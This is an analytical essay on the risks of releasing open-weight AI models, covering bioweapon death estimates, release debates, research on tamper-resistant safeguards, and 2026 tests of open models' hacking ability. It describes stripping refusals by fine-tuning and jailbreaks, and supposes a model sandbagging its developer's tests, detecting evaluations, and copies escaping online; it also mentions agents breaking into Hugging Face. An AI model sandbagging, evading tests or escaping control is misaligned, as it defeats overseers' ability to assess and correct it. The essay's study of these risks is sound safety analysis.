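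In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt estimates 100,000 expected deaths a year from releasing models that can significantly help people with undergraduate-level scientific training make biological weapons. This is a probability-weighted average. In most years nobody would die, and nearly all of the expected deaths come from the small chance of a pandemic as lethal as Covid, which he says killed about 30 million people.

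Greenblatt puts the rise in the yearly chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%". These figures don't quite fit together, because 0.1 per cent of 30 million deaths is 30,000, not 100,000. To reach 100,000, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt may have had a mix of both in mind. He stresses that a few extreme pandemics account for much of the average toll, and that one well-publicised attack could inspire imitators, as mass shootings do in the United States. A reader who takes 0.1 per cent literally should still use 30,000.

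One commenter thought 0.1 per cent was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists could already use cheap, non-biological methods to do far more damage than they do, but mostly don't try. Greenblatt replied that a few slightly competent attempts would justify probabilities this small.

Greenblatt's estimate also depends on comparing release with a world where nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards. But some models on sale in June 2025 lacked such safeguards, and he thought it quite plausible that several of them could give terrorists substantial help, putting the chance at perhaps 35 per cent for OpenAI's o3. If terrorists can get the same help from a closed model, the marginal risk of an open one is lower, though *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm people might do with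 the model later. A release that repeats what is already available also adds little for safety researchers, so accounting for existing models lowers the benefits as well as the expected deaths.

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, allowing for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, so 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. For ordinary benefits to offset that, open weights would have to raise GDP by about 0.1 to 1 per cent more than the same models would if they stayed closed. He doubted that they would. By his figures, someone who ignores later and larger risks should oppose release.

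### How other forecasts compare

Greenblatt believed his estimate was similar to those of experts in the field. Published forecasts are compatible with it, but they vary widely, and none covers exactly the same question.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers AI that enables an extra 10 per cent of science undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. The probability rises by more than in Greenblatt's estimate, but expected deaths are a tenth of his because the report's figures imply fewer deaths per epidemic, about 2 million. Expected deaths would be higher if AI could also discover new viruses.

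Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. Their median forecast was a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. That rose to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most of the experts expected AI to take until after 2030 to do that, but o3 had done it by April 2025.

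The institute then surveyed a different group about Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the model group to finish the three main tasks, but only 5 per cent did. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. It would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of people without them.

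| Estimate | Condition | Rise in yearly chance of an outbreak | Average deaths per outbreak needed to reach 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* | Open models significantly help amateurs | Somewhat more than 0.1 points | Up to 100 million |
| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | 10 per cent more undergraduates can make a pathogen | 0.5 points | 20 million |
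| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches top virologists on a test | 1.2 points | 8 million |
| Parry and colleagues | Models make novices five times as likely to succeed | 0.4 points | 25 million |

The division in the last column shows that the other forecasts could produce Greenblatt's total if outbreaks are typically very large. But forecasters disagree widely. In the first round of the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, 200 times as high.

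The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. Experts in the first put the risk at 1.5 per cent if AI passed the virology test. AI had passed it by the time of the second survey, yet the median forecaster still put the risk at 0.3 per cent. The surveys sampled different groups, but people seem to have given the test more weight as a hypothetical than they did once a model had passed it.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers another check. It uses two sets of forecasts for each person's yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic, in which advancing science raises that chance by 0.0021 or 0.0385 percentage points in the late 2030s. With 8 billion people, that means about 170,000 or 3 million extra deaths a year. Greenblatt's 100,000 is equivalent to 0.00125 points, a little over half of the lower figure, and covers the contribution of only one technology.

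Greenblatt does not appear to have published a revised estimate. The trial gives him little reason to, since his figure of 100,000 applies only if models help amateurs. The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 may not have helped them.

### The break-even point

Greenblatt thinks there is roughly a 30 per cent chance of AI takeover. He expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, or 1.6 billion people, through takeover and other causes. If a year of open release kills 100,000 people, it therefore saves as many lives as it takes if it prevents one in 16,000 of those deaths. Weights stay in circulation, so people might keep dying from a release until society has better defences. If that took ten years, a million people would die, and the release would have to prevent one in 1,600 of the expected deaths.

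Someone far less worried about AI gets a similar answer. If they expect AI to kill 1 per cent of humanity on average, the later toll is 80 million, and release has to reduce it by one part in 800 to offset a single year's expected deaths. This threshold is based only on people alive today, so anyone who also cares about future generations, or about humans keeping control of their future, would set it lower.

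The threshold is so low that almost any real effect on later risk, good or bad, decides whether release is justified. Suppose a release either saves B lives by lowering later risk or loses B lives by raising it. If q is the chance that it helps, the expected number of lives saved is (2q − 1) × B. The release breaks even when this equals the deaths from biological attacks. The table shows how confident someone would have to be that release helps.

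| Size of the effect on later risk | 10,000 deaths from attacks | 100,000 deaths | 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points (800,000 lives) | 50.6% | 56% | Never worth it |
| 0.1 points (8 million lives) | 50.06% | 50.6% | 56% |
| 1 point (80 million lives) | 50.006% | 50.06% | 50.6% |

The number of deaths from biological attacks affects the decision only if release has a very small effect on later risk. If the effect is as large as a tenth of a percentage point, someone who is 51 per cent sure that release helps should support it whether attacks kill 10,000 people or 100,000, while someone who is 49 per cent sure should oppose it even if it caused no biological attacks.

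Greenblatt did not estimate that effect. He wrote that it depends on hard quantitative questions about the value of extra alignment research and public awareness, and said only that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths. The calculation helps show people who fear takeover that a large number of deaths does not settle the question, but it doesn't establish that release is right, because nobody can tell a 51 per cent chance of helping from a 49 per cent chance.

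### What could make release harmful on balance

Greenblatt acknowledges one harm, which is that open weights help capabilities research outside the AI companies. More speculatively, he notes that open models could slow progress by taking revenue from the largest companies, which would then attract less investment. He would also oppose a release that revealed important new training methods to competitors who did not already have them. In 2025 this seldom mattered, because most AI companies already leaked so much.

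Governments can also use open weights. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that North Korea probably could not build a frontier model from scratch but might be able to fine-tune one on a large scale. Dickson worries about what hostile states with armies, hackers and computing power could do with models only a year behind the frontier, especially if they feared that the balance of power was about to shift against them permanently. Richard Ngo thought in 2024 that people were too frightened of terrorists and should worry more about North Korea becoming able to kill billions. Billions of deaths would be thousands of times Greenblatt's yearly figure, so even a very small increase in their probability could cancel the research benefit.

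A third possibility is that the published model is itself the danger. Another commenter imagined a model that deliberately performs badly on its developer's tests, so the developer thinks it harmless and publishes it, and copies then spread and act on their own. Such deception during testing has become easier to imagine, since *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes frontier models as increasingly able to tell tests from real use. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that such risks are far harder to control in open models than inside laboratories, and that nobody has a workable plan for controlling them.

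In *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, Ngo took rogue AI seriously but thought that copies spreading across the internet would not gain much power. He worried more about AIs that influential institutions put to work and that then seize power from inside. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter made a related argument, quoted by Willison, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If Ngo is right, rogue open copies would change the later death toll only slightly, but the threshold is so low that a slight change could still decide whether the benefits outweigh the deaths.

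The benefits are uncertain too. Most safety researchers work on small models, so publishing a very capable one may help their research only modestly. The other benefit Greenblatt cited was public awareness of what AI can do. That argument was stronger in June 2025 than it is now, after a summer in which a closed-model company's agents broke into Hugging Face and politicians talked about AI safety for months.

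Some measures are worth taking whatever the effect on later risk. Greenblatt thought much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the danger from models at this level. In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, the estimated risk rose to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if companies also kept frontier models closed and hard to jailbreak and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts judged these measures together, so their answer doesn't show how much keeping the weights closed would reduce the risk by itself.

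### Concentration of power

People who support open release often care more about who controls AI than about alignment research. In *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), Sam Marks reported, without endorsing, the argument that closing access would concentrate power in a few AI companies. He imagined a very capable closed model keeping the world safe by watching for attacks throughout the economy, and said this would work for as long as people could trust the model. His proposal illustrates the concern about power, because people would also have to trust whoever ran the model.

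Scott Alexander takes the argument more seriously. On Astral Codex Ten, he suggests that if the future comes to depend on AI, owning a model could separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". He believes people could still avoid serfdom without open models, but in fewer and harder ways. Elizabeth Seger called this the clearest argument for open models in October 2026, though in 2023 she had doubted that they spread influence as widely as enthusiasts claimed.

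AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) makes the strongest version of the case for open release. It warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small firms and public agencies have to automate their work with tools they can only rent from a handful of companies. It argues that open models that trail the closed ones are not enough, because people would still have to rent the best tools. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that nobody can reduce more cheaply.

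Greenblatt could not easily use this argument. He accepts 100,000 deaths a year only because he thinks loss of control is likely, whereas AI Frontiers considers it too speculative to justify restrictions, citing wide disagreement among experts. If AI Frontiers is right, he loses his main reason for tolerating the deaths. Given the risk he sees, requiring confident evidence before any restriction also looks reckless.

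Critics doubt that open weights spread power as much as their supporters hope. Anyone can download a model, but only an organisation with a great many chips can run millions of copies. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, agrees that many different models may reduce concentration and keep everyone from thinking alike. But he asks who will pay to train them, since volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, while training a model takes expensive hardware and energy. He suspects that Chinese industrial policy pays for part of the current supply, and that open developers may be benefiting from closed companies' spending if the claims that they distil closed models are true. People who use open models to avoid depending on companies in San Francisco may come to depend on Beijing instead. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind,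 and he admits that open models are a lifeline for his own research. AI Frontiers concedes that only firms with profitable businesses elsewhere may be able to give frontier models away, and perhaps only for a time.

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei's greatest fear was a different kind of concentration of power, in which an authoritarian state has the most powerful AI. Open models that trail the best systems by several months would do little to stop such a state, or a company planning a coup with its best internal system.

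Open weights probably protect people better against a supplier that raises prices, imposes rules or cuts them off than against someone trying to seize power outright. Protection against suppliers is valuable, but it is hard to see it outweighing 100,000 deaths a year. Even a small reduction in the risk of a seizure of power could easily outweigh those deaths, but open weights help least with that risk. Greenblatt's best link between the two protections is that public awareness of AI makes it harder to use AI in a coup.

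### Accepting deaths for an uncertain benefit

Greenblatt calls open release at this level "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. Defenders can point out that the people who bear the risk also share the benefit. Suppose a release gave everyone a 1 in 80,000 chance of dying in a biological attack (about 100,000 expected deaths worldwide) but cut everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Each person would be safer overall and might well agree to the release in advance, much as people accept a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect.

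Vaccines also have safeguards that open release lacks. A regulator checks that a vaccine works, and people can refuse it, but nobody can opt out of living in a world with public model weights. Most people would also not accept that release makes them safer, since they do not share Greenblatt's estimate of takeover risk or his guess about how open weights affect it. A vaccine that turns out to be harmful can also be withdrawn, unlike released weights.

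Greenblatt acknowledges this problem, writing that it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for an AI company to release a model with a reasonable chance of being this dangerous, unless a legitimate and impartial body, such as a well-informed and representative citizens' assembly, had made the decision. One can agree with him and still think that release would probably save lives on balance. A company that expected an additive to prevent more deaths than it caused would still have no right to put it in a city's water supply without asking.

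It is in some tension with his advice on campaigning. If a release would be aggressive, people have good grounds to object to it even if its expected effects are good, so they need not claim that it does net harm. They could ask who gave the company the right to decide, which is not among his examples of useful criticism.

That question applies to companies that withhold models too. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that an institution controlling access to the frontier can begin to see itself as the governor of the technology, and that "good intentions are not a governance system". A company that keeps a model closed also decides for everyone, and if open weights do reduce later risk, its caution leads to deaths. But it can still publish the weights later if it turns out to be wrong, while publication cannot be undone.

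Alexander's position is easier to defend on this point because he does not claim that the benefits of open release justify the deaths. He admits that accepting billion-dollar hacks or deaths from anthrax sounds callous, but he is only declining to fight for a policy he expects to be defeated, a choice people often have to make. Greenblatt goes further and judges that the benefits of open release probably outweigh the harms.

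Both could support a rule requiring a company to make its case in public before it publishes such a model. Even AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, mandatory outside tests and a documented decision that accounts for foreseeable risks. Greenblatt similarly wanted companies that weaken their safety commitments to make a clear public argument that discusses the real downsides, though he thought they were unlikely to do so.

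## Can safeguards be built into weights that anyone can alter?

Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year applies to open models that can help amateurs make biological weapons. If developers could publish models without that ability, and nobody could easily restore it, people could keep most of the benefits of open release with far fewer expected deaths.

Some members of the AI safety community now work on this problem. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) sets out a research agenda for it and says that a good future with AI will involve both open and closed models. The co-authors include Elizabeth Seger, Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, who wrote the 2024 paper on marginal risk with Kapoor. Hendrycks can believe that both kinds of model have a place and still want to lock down the most dangerous weights,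 so his name on the paper doesn't show that he has softened. Casper subtitled his November 2025 talk "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable", and anyone who thinks releases are inevitable has a reason to make them safer, even if they would prefer to stop them.

### Why refusals do not last

Someone who downloads a model doesn't have to run the filters that protect a closed service and has no account that can be suspended, so refusal training is the only safeguard left. A model learns most of what it knows before that stage, from trillions of words of text. Refusal training is much shorter and mainly teaches the model to decline to use some of what it has learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues that describes such later training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact. Further training can undo the refusal training,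 and a business that adapts a model to its own documents may weaken it by accident.

Researchers measure a safeguard by how many steps of hostile training it survives. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples and its weights change slightly. According to Casper, the best defences that developers add after the initial training last "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best". Casper and colleagues put the record at several hundred steps, counting only tests by people other than the inventors. Inventors often say their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of examples. These figures are closer than they look, because each step may use 16 examples or more.

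In late 2025 Casper also found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered specifically to remove their safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone. These upload counts reveal little about how many people use the models or why. Some users may just be tired of refusals, but a criminal can also download one of these models without knowing how to remove safeguards.

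### Training models to resist tampering

One response is to make the later training harder to undo. In a method called circuit breaking, developers record the model's internal activity as it processes harmful text, then train the model until that activity is scrambled, while trying to leave its other activity unchanged. Other researchers simulate attacks during training and teach the model to withstand them.

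O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking worked well, but that further training, even on harmless text, quickly undid it. Casper and colleagues report that the methods that survive several rounds of training tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. They suspect there may be a fundamental limit on how thoroughly later training can remove what a model has already learned. Casper described progress as very limited, though he was optimistic about some new ideas.

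### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at EleutherAI or the British government's AI Security Institute, tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on the same collection without material related to biological weapons.

Their filter first searched each document for a list of specialist terms. About 91 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. A stricter version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version sent some of them to a small classifier, which kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

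O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on a multiple-choice version, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. On a harder version without the options, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The researchers then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added later.

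Ten thousand steps is not many for a determined attacker, since the attack took about 17 hours on two processors and continuing would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good text to train on. The harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. They admit that nobody has measured how much of an obstacle this is. It would probably stop an amateur, who needs the model because he lacks the expertise to collect such text, but it might not stop a government.

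The study has two other limits. First, the models were weak for their size. The researchers stopped training once the models could answer half of the original multiple-choice questions, so they were comparing the filtered models with one that itself had fairly little knowledge. Second, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them. They did well on a set of 1,000 questions when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence or combination of defences withstood further training together with supplied documents.

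A model that searches the web could therefore make up for what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who could find the documents through a search tool would gain little from the model. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search better than novices, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge might also search badly, but they know of no direct test on large models.

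### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A company could train one model with virology and one without, but that doubles the cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Researchers at the company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic.

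They add several small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject:

1. When the model trains on ordinary text, the training mainly changes the shared core.
2. When it trains on virology papers, the training always changes the virology module and only sometimes changes the core.
3. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module, and most of what the model learned from those papers goes with it.

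One training run therefore stands in for several. With five versions of a model, GRAM cost a fifth as much as filtering.

Roland and colleagues scored models on each subject by comparing them with an ordinary model. A score of 0.6 means that the model predicts text about the subject as well as an ordinary model that has done 60 per cent of its training. In a trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on average on the subjects it was meant to keep, and filtering scored 0.96. On stories about deadlines, one of the subjects it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. A model that has never seen such stories can still predict much of their text, because they share most of their language with other stories.

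They repeated the experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM again worked almost as well as filtering, and the models' deficit in the removed subjects grew as their size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But their attacker had only about half a million tokens for retraining, several hundred times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used. They call this a limited adversary and expect a stronger one to recover some of the knowledge.

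GRAM suits a closed service, where a company can turn a module on for customers it trusts. A developer could also delete the module from the weights before publishing them. Amodei, in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, cited the work as a promising way to make open models safer. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its largest models, and says that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

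### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing a model, developers also need to know what an attacker could do with it. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained it further on biology and hacking, and compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from China.

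On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss slightly beat o3 on one and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. It never beat o3 at hacking, and no model completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. The extra hacking training barely helped, because the model mostly failed at general skills such as managing its time and using tools. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High" risk in either field, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

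Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already public. But the conclusion that gpt-oss was safe enough also depends on OpenAI's view that o3 was below "High", and Greenblatt was less sure of that. If o3 could substantially help terrorists, releasing a model that matched it on outside tests was more serious than OpenAI thought.

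Wallace and colleagues also warn that comparing each model only with the previous one can hide growth in the total risk. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model by its own changing standard, without outside oversight.

The test also produced a result that seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, yet the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability without the same cuts. Both findings can be right, because halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering may work only if it is thorough, and complain that companies publish too little for anyone to check.

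### What remains unsolved, and what developers do

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five groups. They also read the published reports on the ten most downloaded language model families of 2025, one per organisation, to see which kinds of safeguard the developers mentioned.

| Area | Open problems | Developers who mention it, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering prevents; how to filter text in many languages at scale; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data | 6 |
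| Tamper-resistant training | How to remove knowledge for good; how to teach false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; how to stop a model from using dangerous documents | 0 |
| Tampering tests | What the standard tests should be; which alterations to include; which attacks and defences matter most; how to test thousands of models | 1 |
| Staged release | How to protect the part of a model that a company keeps private; how to make divided models fast; whether locking a model to certain hardware or encrypting it is practical | 0 |
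| Tracing | How to make watermarks that survive alteration; how to work out which model came from which; how to prove what a developer trained on | 0 |

OpenAI was the only developer that reported tampering tests, which it ran on gpt-oss. The counts cover only what developers reported, and some may have done more. Casper and colleagues also note that companies have little incentive to do this research. Some of the problems have already proved hard to solve. For example, when O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false biology, the models' scores on the biothreat questions often rose.

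Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was one of the ten, and its report mentioned none of the five areas. In 2026 the non-profit SaferAI tested a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind the best closed models on hacking and biology but refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

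Refusals are the easiest safeguard to remove, so their absence makes little difference to a skilled attacker, though it matters more for people who wouldn't know where to find an altered version. The lack of refusals also has a benefit, as Hugging Face's staff found when they needed GLM-5.2 in July. The missing framework is more worrying, because when a developer publishes no assessment, outsiders can't tell whether it looked for the dangers that OpenAI looked for.

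### Release in tiers

If safeguards cannot make every model safe to publish, a company could restrict access to each model according to its danger, as the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes in *Beyond the Binary*. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a set danger threshold but was valuable to science, only credentialed researchers could download it, as with medical databases such as UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox, an environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no arrangement made a model safe, nobody outside the company would have access to it.

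The scheme depends on several things that do not exist yet:

- **Thresholds.** Someone has to decide which abilities put a model in which tier and how to test for them. The authors want government AI safety institutes to lead, with experts in fields such as biosecurity, but the institutes have different priorities.
- **Money and staff.** Developers would have to vet applicants and run the sandboxes.
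- **Wide adoption.** People can download a model anywhere, so one developer that ignores the tiers can undo the others' caution. The authors note that in 2025 Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 while DeepSeek published an open model with higher general benchmark scores.

Releasing weights only to verified researchers is also fragile, because one of them can leak the file, as somebody did with Meta's first LLaMA model. Keeping the model in a sandbox is safer, but researchers could then record or change its activations only in ways the sandbox allowed. A developer could also publish part of a model and run the rest on its own servers, but Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small.

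### Biology, hacking and loss of control

The defences work best for biology. Dangerous biological knowledge is specialised, a model learns it from a small share of its training text, and an amateur would struggle to restore it once it has been filtered out. Better screening of DNA orders would also catch some of the people filtering fails to stop. No public study has shown that filtering still works in a large, capable model with web access, so developers cannot yet rely on it alone.

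Hacking is harder to separate out, because the knowledge that helps someone break into a program also helps someone repair it. According to Moonshot figures quoted by Metro Libre, the company's restrictions on Kimi K3.1 Pro lowered the model's score on a hard hacking test by less than ten percentage points. One possible reason, suggested by OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, is that a model's hacking is limited by its general skill with tools and long tasks. If so, each improvement in that skill makes it a better hacker, whatever its developer filters out. GRAM's cybersecurity results do not settle whether hacking can be separated out, because the module learned from academic papers and the researchers tested only how well the models predicted such text.

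These methods help least against loss of control. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts but not tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes got models that were easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs to know something about bad behaviour to avoid it. Deceiving people and resisting shutdown seem more like tendencies than facts, and even if a developer trained them out, someone else could train them back in. OpenAI left self-improvement out of its worst-case test because it thought gpt-oss was far from the danger level. Better tracing might help investigators find where a rogue copy came from, but ordinary alterations often remove current watermarks. So people who mainly fear AI takeover, as Greenblatt and Alexander do, have little reason yet to expect safeguards in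 the weights to prevent it.

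## Have open models reached the capabilities at which these authors said they would object?

If developers can't yet build lasting safeguards into open weights, the risk of releasing them depends heavily on what the models can do. Three of the people who accepted open release, or declined to fight it, also described a point at which they would object.

- Ryan Greenblatt, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, expected open release to "probably be bad" once models could make algorithmic progress in AI perhaps 1.5 times as fast, or could replicate and adapt autonomously, meaning that they could copy themselves and keep themselves running without human help. He also named significant help with research into new biological weapons, though he was less sure about that one.
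- Beren Millidge wrote in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023) that his view held only while the situation was "approximately maintained", with open models well behind the leading companies. His other two limits were open models that push the frontier themselves and published agents that can escape and survive online.
- Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, would wait for the "first foreshock", or first small disaster. This is an event, not a capability, and he does not promise to start campaigning himself when it comes.

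Millidge also described a danger that could arise before open models take the lead. A model may have abilities that nobody has drawn out yet, which he calls an overhang. If an open model near the frontier had a large overhang, its many users might find those abilities faster than a company's staff could, and the model might improve much faster than its closed rivals.

None of the three named hacking skill itself as a limit. But hacking is the most likely source of Alexander's first incident, and an agent that had to survive on the internet would probably need some hacking skill. Hacking is also the dangerous ability that outsiders have tested most thoroughly in open models.

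### How well open models can hack

In AISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or could not sustain a long task. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into.

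The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was then four months old, and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models, The Decoder reported.

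Then Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. On 14 August the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days later Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned publicly about open models with hacking skills at or near the frontier. OpenAI had signed the open letter in favour of open weights only a few weeks before.

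On 29 September, Anthropic published its own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to turn flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a rough calculation that treats the attempts as independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time. It also reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of 100 tasks from a harder internal benchmark. Mythos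 Preview did so in 6 per cent, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. These numbers are too small to rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had also scored zero.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unreported flaws in software. In one session the model found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. In another test the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an attack from two flaws that were already public. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40. The second kind of attack may matter more to ordinary victims, because many organisations take weeks to install a fix after a flaw becomes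 public.

In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking to date and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3's August launch, so the two assessments agree. Within four months, GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated Mythos Preview's jump in the ability to build attacks from individual flaws.

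GLM-5.3 did much worse at long attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 scenarios that each required several dependent steps, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed model that completed all 12 of its scenarios. The sets of scenarios differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

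Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 relied heavily on memory when it looked for flaws in open-source programs. Code it had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Some benchmark scores may therefore overstate how well the model would do against unfamiliar software, though Anthropic's sessions on unreported flaws suggest that it can do more than recall.

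### Objections to Anthropic's report

Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to list its shares. It added that people were already well known to be able to strip the refusals from downloaded weights. CAISI's agreement removes much of the reason to suspect Anthropic's motives, although CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

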